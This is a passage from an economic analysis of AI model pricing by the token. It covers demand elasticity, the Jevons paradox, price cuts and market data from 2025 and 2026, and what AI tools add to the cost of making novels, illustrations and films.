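| Commissioned illustration | Many | Partly | Yes | Yes, especially for personal use |
| Translation | Many | Mostly | Yes | Probably |
| Stock images | Many artists, but the platform sets the price | Partly | No | Some |
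| Genre novels | Many | Partly | No | Limited by reading time |
| Cinema films | Few | No | No | Limited by time |

Commissioned illustration and translation are the most similar to computing and lighting. On Mihuashi, making illustration cheaper to produce led to lower prices and many more orders. Routine work, such as a product description or a simple logo, follows this pattern most closely because clients readily switch suppliers. A portrait by a particular artist follows it less closely because the artist has no close rival, even though each portrait takes time to draw.

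A large fall in the price of genre novels would have to come mainly from closer competition between similar titles. The use of AI models, which companies sell by the token, is much more like computing than any of the books, films or songs people make with them are.

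## What users pay for AI models as running them gets cheaper

Businesses that build on AI models usually pay by the token, a unit of text of roughly three quarters of a word. Training a model is a first-copy cost, but every request also takes time on expensive chips, so each token has a marginal cost. Better chips and software lower that marginal cost, and competition usually pushes sellers to pass such savings on to buyers.

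### A thousandfold fall and a steady average price

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses price and usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection, and records from business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The price data begin in July 2023, and most of the usage figures cover 2025. The paper compares models using an index that combines eight tests of science, programming, mathematics and other skills.

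One analysis tracked the price of the cheapest model at each level of ability. The price of a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell in two years to a thousandth of what it had been, or about 32-fold a year. Separately, the research group Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid hardly changed during 2025. Input tokens, the text a customer sends, stayed close to $1 per million, while output tokens, the text the model writes, ranged between about $2 and $4 per million.

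The average price paid can stay flat while the price of a given ability falls, because customers kept moving to better models. The median token on OpenRouter came from a model that scored 0.30 on the index in January 2025 and 0.44 in December. Suppose the best model costs $3 per million tokens, and a year later a model with the same ability costs 30 cents while a better one costs $3. A developer who always buys the best still pays $3, and one whose needs have not changed pays 30 cents. If most developers always buy the best, the average price stays about the same.

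Some AI models, known as closed models, stay under the control of the companies that make them. According to Demirer and colleagues, most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and new versions often cost the same as the old ones. A price index that followed the same models over time would therefore show very little change.

Many customers don't need the best model. In late 2025, programmers on OpenRouter used models with an average score of 0.51, while people translating text used models that averaged 0.32 and paid 17 cents per million input tokens. Customers with modest, unchanging needs have gained the most from falling prices.

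### Cheap models that most customers don't choose

Anyone can download and run an open model. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same score. According to their paper's introduction, open models' share of use was consistently below 30 percent, but the detailed results show it rising from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then returning to 25 percent by December. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeat the thousandfold fall and the 90 percent price gap in the paper's 2026 journal version.

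Customers may know about abilities that the index doesn't measure, or they may value a familiar brand, privacy and customer support. In either case, closed models are differentiated goods, and their owners can charge more than the cost of running them. An open model is closer to a standard product because many companies can offer the same one, more than 20 in some cases. Weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5 percent of weeks for open models and 0.9 percent for closed models.

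### What elasticity means for total spending

When the price of tokens falls, customers use more of them, so total spending can go either way. If the elasticity of demand is a constant e and the price falls to a fraction r of its old level, then

new spending = old spending × r^(1 − e).

For a 90 percent price cut, r is 0.1.

| Elasticity | Tokens used | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | down 68% |
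| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.11 | 12.9 times as many | up 29% |
| 1.5 | 31.6 times as many | up 216% |

An elasticity above one can also produce the Jevons paradox, in which a technology uses more resources in total after it becomes more efficient. If competition keeps the price of tokens equal to the cost of running the model, higher spending on tokens means higher spending on chips and electricity.

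Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity by comparing companies that offer the same open model. They measured how a company's sales of the model changed when it charged more or less than its rivals on a given day. This holds the model's quality constant, which matters because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. The estimated elasticity rose from 0.55 without this adjustment to 1.08 and 1.11 with it. Allowing for error, the second of these could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true figure could be below one. Some of the response to price is also automatic, because OpenRouter's software can send requests to cheaper companies without the customer choosing them.

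Total market demand should respond less to price than this, because a company that cuts its price takes some customers from its rivals. Suppose ten companies each sell 100 tokens of the same model. One cuts its price by 10 percent and sells 11 more tokens, nine of them taken from rivals. Its own elasticity is about 1.1, but the market has grown by only two tokens. If all ten cut their prices by 10 percent, none would take customers from the others and each would sell two more tokens, so the elasticity of the whole market is only 0.2.

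Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. Demand could respond much more over several years, because businesses need time to find new uses for AI and redesign their work around it.

### Higher prices in spring, lower prices by autumn

Early in 2026, some people in the industry expected AI to become more expensive. May Habib, the chief executive of the AI company Writer, predicted in Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* that AI companies would raise prices because they were about to go public.

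Several new models cost more. The software developer Simon Willison, who blogs about model prices, described Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as "more expensive" (Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*). In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 kept the previous version's list price but split English text into about 40 percent more tokens, so the same document cost more to process. An introductory discount roughly cancelled this increase until the end of August.

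Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the average price American businesses on its expense platform paid per million tokens fell 41 percent, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September.

These averages are far below the list prices of leading models because most tokens are repeated input, which the model has processed before and companies charge much less for. On the day Fable 5 came out, Willison used about 58.7 million tokens for $82.92, or $1.41 per million. About 98 percent of them were repeated input, which cost a tenth of the normal input price.

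The largest cut to an existing model came on July 30, when OpenAI lowered the price of its smallest current model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent, from $1 to 20 cents per million input tokens. It also cut the price of the mid-range Terra by 20 percent, but did not change the price of Sol, then its best model. ChatGPT subscribers still paid the same each month, but their use of Terra and Luna counted for less against their limits, so they could use those models more.

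OpenAI reported that engineering improvements had lowered the cost of running its models by 20 percent, but it cut the price of Luna by 80 percent. The mark-up on Luna must therefore have shrunk too, unless Luna was already selling at a loss or had become much cheaper to run than the other models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes growing pressure from cheaper Chinese open models.

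New versions lowered prices further in the autumn. The table gives list prices per million tokens, with input first and output second.

| Model line | Price by June 2026 | Price of newest version in November 2026 | Change in input price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 | down 90% |
| Anthropic Haiku | $1 / $5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | down 90% |
| OpenAI Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $1 / $5 | down 60% |
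| OpenAI Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 | down 60% |
| Anthropic Fable | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 | down 20% |

The price of OpenAI's best model nevertheless rose. In June that model was Sol, at $5 per million input tokens. By November OpenAI had a stronger one, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8. A customer who always bought the best model therefore paid 60 percent more for input, even though the price on every line of the table had fallen.

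Google initially priced Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at $2 for input and $10 for output, and announced that both prices would double on December 1. The lower prices were partly meant to attract customers, like the early prices of some streaming services.

Prices per token are also an imperfect guide to the cost of a task, because models use different numbers of tokens to do the same work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same list prices, but the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that its tests cost $13,129 to run on Fable and $5,324 on Astra, in figures reproduced by Willison.

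### Lower list prices or cheaper choices?

The average price businesses pay can fall because AI companies cut prices or because customers choose cheaper models. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, said both had happened (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). Some businesses now give employees a cheaper model by default.

According to Ramp's figures, the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September. If these models cost three times as much per token as the others, the shift would have lowered the average price by about 8 percent. Even if the other models had been free, it would have lowered the average by only 15 percent. Over about the same period, the average price of OpenAI's tokens fell by 38 percent, to 48 cents, and that of Anthropic's by 22 percent, to 90 cents. Price cuts were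 therefore probably the main cause of these declines, although some customers may also have moved to cheaper models among the most advanced ones or among the others.

The causes of the fall since March are less certain. Another Ramp page gives an average price of $0.72 for April. If that is comparable with the March figure, most of the fall happened before OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices in the summer. But the April figure could cover a different mix of customers.

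Other data also show prices falling, but by different amounts. Enterprise DNA's *LLM token prices have fallen almost 60% since May* reports that Silicon Data's index fell from $2.07 to $0.97 between May and the end of August, a drop of 53 percent, not almost 60. The data company YipitData found that prices fell by 39 percent in the second half of 2025 but by only 6 percent in early 2026. It linked part of the 2025 fall to customers moving between AI companies, so its average also reflects more than list prices.

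Customers' reluctance to pay for the best model limits what AI companies can charge. In its first month, Fable 5 accounted for 6 percent of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought and 11.4 percent of their spending on Anthropic models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Sol, which cost about half as much as Fable, accounted for a quarter of OpenAI's tokens. Many businesses evidently thought Fable's extra ability was not worth the price.

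### What happened when OpenRouter cut prices by 90 percent

A temporary discount is a more direct test of how customers respond to price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a sale from July 27 to August 14, when Luna and Terra cost half their list price. OpenAI's own price cuts took effect on July 30, bringing the total reduction from pre-sale prices to 90 percent for Luna and 60 percent for Terra.

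Average daily use of Luna was 13.8 times as high during the sale as in the weeks before it. If elasticity is constant, it equals the logarithm of the increase in use divided by the logarithm of the fall in price:

elasticity = log(13.8) / log(10) ≈ 1.14.

Customers used 13.8 times as many tokens at a tenth of the price, so they spent 1.38 times as much as before.

| | Luna | Terra |
|---|---|---|
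| Price compared with before the sale | 10% | 40% |
| Tokens used | 13.8 times as many | 5.6 times as many |
| Elasticity | 1.14 | 1.88 |
| Total spending | up 38% | up 124% |

These calculations assume the full discount applied from the start. Luna was only half price for the first three days, and allowing for this raises its elasticity to about 1.2 and the increase in spending to about 50 percent. Use of Sol, which launched on the same day but was not discounted during the sale, rose by 11 percent, so general growth in demand for the new models accounts for only a small part of Luna's increase.

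The elasticity of demand for AI as a whole was probably much lower, because some of this use replaced use of other models. The two discounted models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent. OpenRouter calculates that about three quarters of this gain came from rival companies' models and the rest from other OpenAI models.

However, a rival can lose market share even if customers use it as much as before. If customers use 100 tokens of other models and add eight tokens of Luna, the other models' share falls from 100 to about 93 percent. OpenRouter also reports that use of models from outside OpenAI rose slightly during the sale. It might have risen faster without the discount, but market shares alone don't show how many tokens customers moved between models.

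Some developers who normally bought directly from OpenAI may also have switched to OpenRouter to get the extra half-price discount. This would have raised OpenRouter's figures without increasing total AI use. According to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026), OpenRouter's data cover only about 2 percent of global use, so even a few large customers could have had a big effect.

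After the sale, the prices of Luna and Terra doubled from their discounted levels, but average daily use rose by another 38 percent. In posts on August 28, OpenRouter credited most of the increase to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. But only about 32 percent of customers who had used the models during the sale used them at all in the following six days.

### More use without much more spending

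Ramp (2026) reported in the spring that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens had grown 13-fold since January 2025. Price cuts alone could not have caused this unless demand was extremely elastic. Better models and new uses, especially in programming, must have shifted the demand curve.

By autumn, spending was growing much more slowly. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending rose by only 1.65 percent in October, while the average token price fell by 21 percent in about a month. If both changes cover the same period, token use rose by nearly 29 percent.

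EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a broader market that includes Chinese models. In one month, use rose by 79 percent, the average price fell by 39 percent and spending rose by 8 percent. If the lower price caused all of the increase in use, the elasticity of demand was about 1.2. If use would have grown by 20 percent anyway, the elasticity was about 0.8.

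Even the lower estimate could be too high. An average price weighted by use falls whenever customers add a lot of work on cheap models, even if no model's price changes. The growth in use then lowers the average price, rather than a lower price causing the growth.

Hourly rents for three kinds of AI chip rose 4 to 11 percent in the same month. Tokens could still become cheaper if each chip produced more of them per hour, or if AI companies accepted smaller margins. We don't have figures for what each company spends to run its models, so we can't calculate how much of a cost saving reaches customers.

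### The AI bill for a finished work

These prices are part of the cost of making creative works with AI. A 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens long. At November's list prices, generating a single draft would cost 6 cents with Luna and $4.80 with Fable. If rejected drafts and the model's hidden reasoning raised the total to 20 times as many tokens, or 2.4 million, the cost would be $1.20 with Luna and $96 with Fable.

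The novel in the first section had a first-copy cost of $900 with AI tools. Even the $96 bill would be 11 percent of that, and an 80 percent cut in the model's price would save the writer about $77. The saving would lower only the first-copy cost, so the most profitable price for the novel would stay at $5.

Single images are cheap too. Language models can draw by writing code that describes shapes, and Willison tests new models by asking for a pelican riding a bicycle. In November 2026, these drawings cost between about 2 and 89 cents each. An illustrator who generated 20 drafts at 20 cents each would spend $4, or about 7 percent of the price of a $60 portrait. If the model's price halved, the illustrator would save $2, which would matter far less than a tool that saved an hour of their time.

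Video costs more, and the costs film-makers report vary enormously. Software and computing for *Dreams of Violets* cost $2,000, or about $27 per finished minute. Studio Meta-K's estimate for a 100-minute film is up to $366,000, or about $3,660 per minute. The difference probably reflects how many attempts each shot needs as well as the price of the models.

AI made everything on screen in *Dreams of Violets*, but even so, fees for AI models would be only about 12 percent of the film's total cost if the director's time were worth $5,000 a month. Halving those fees would cut the total cost by about 6 percent.
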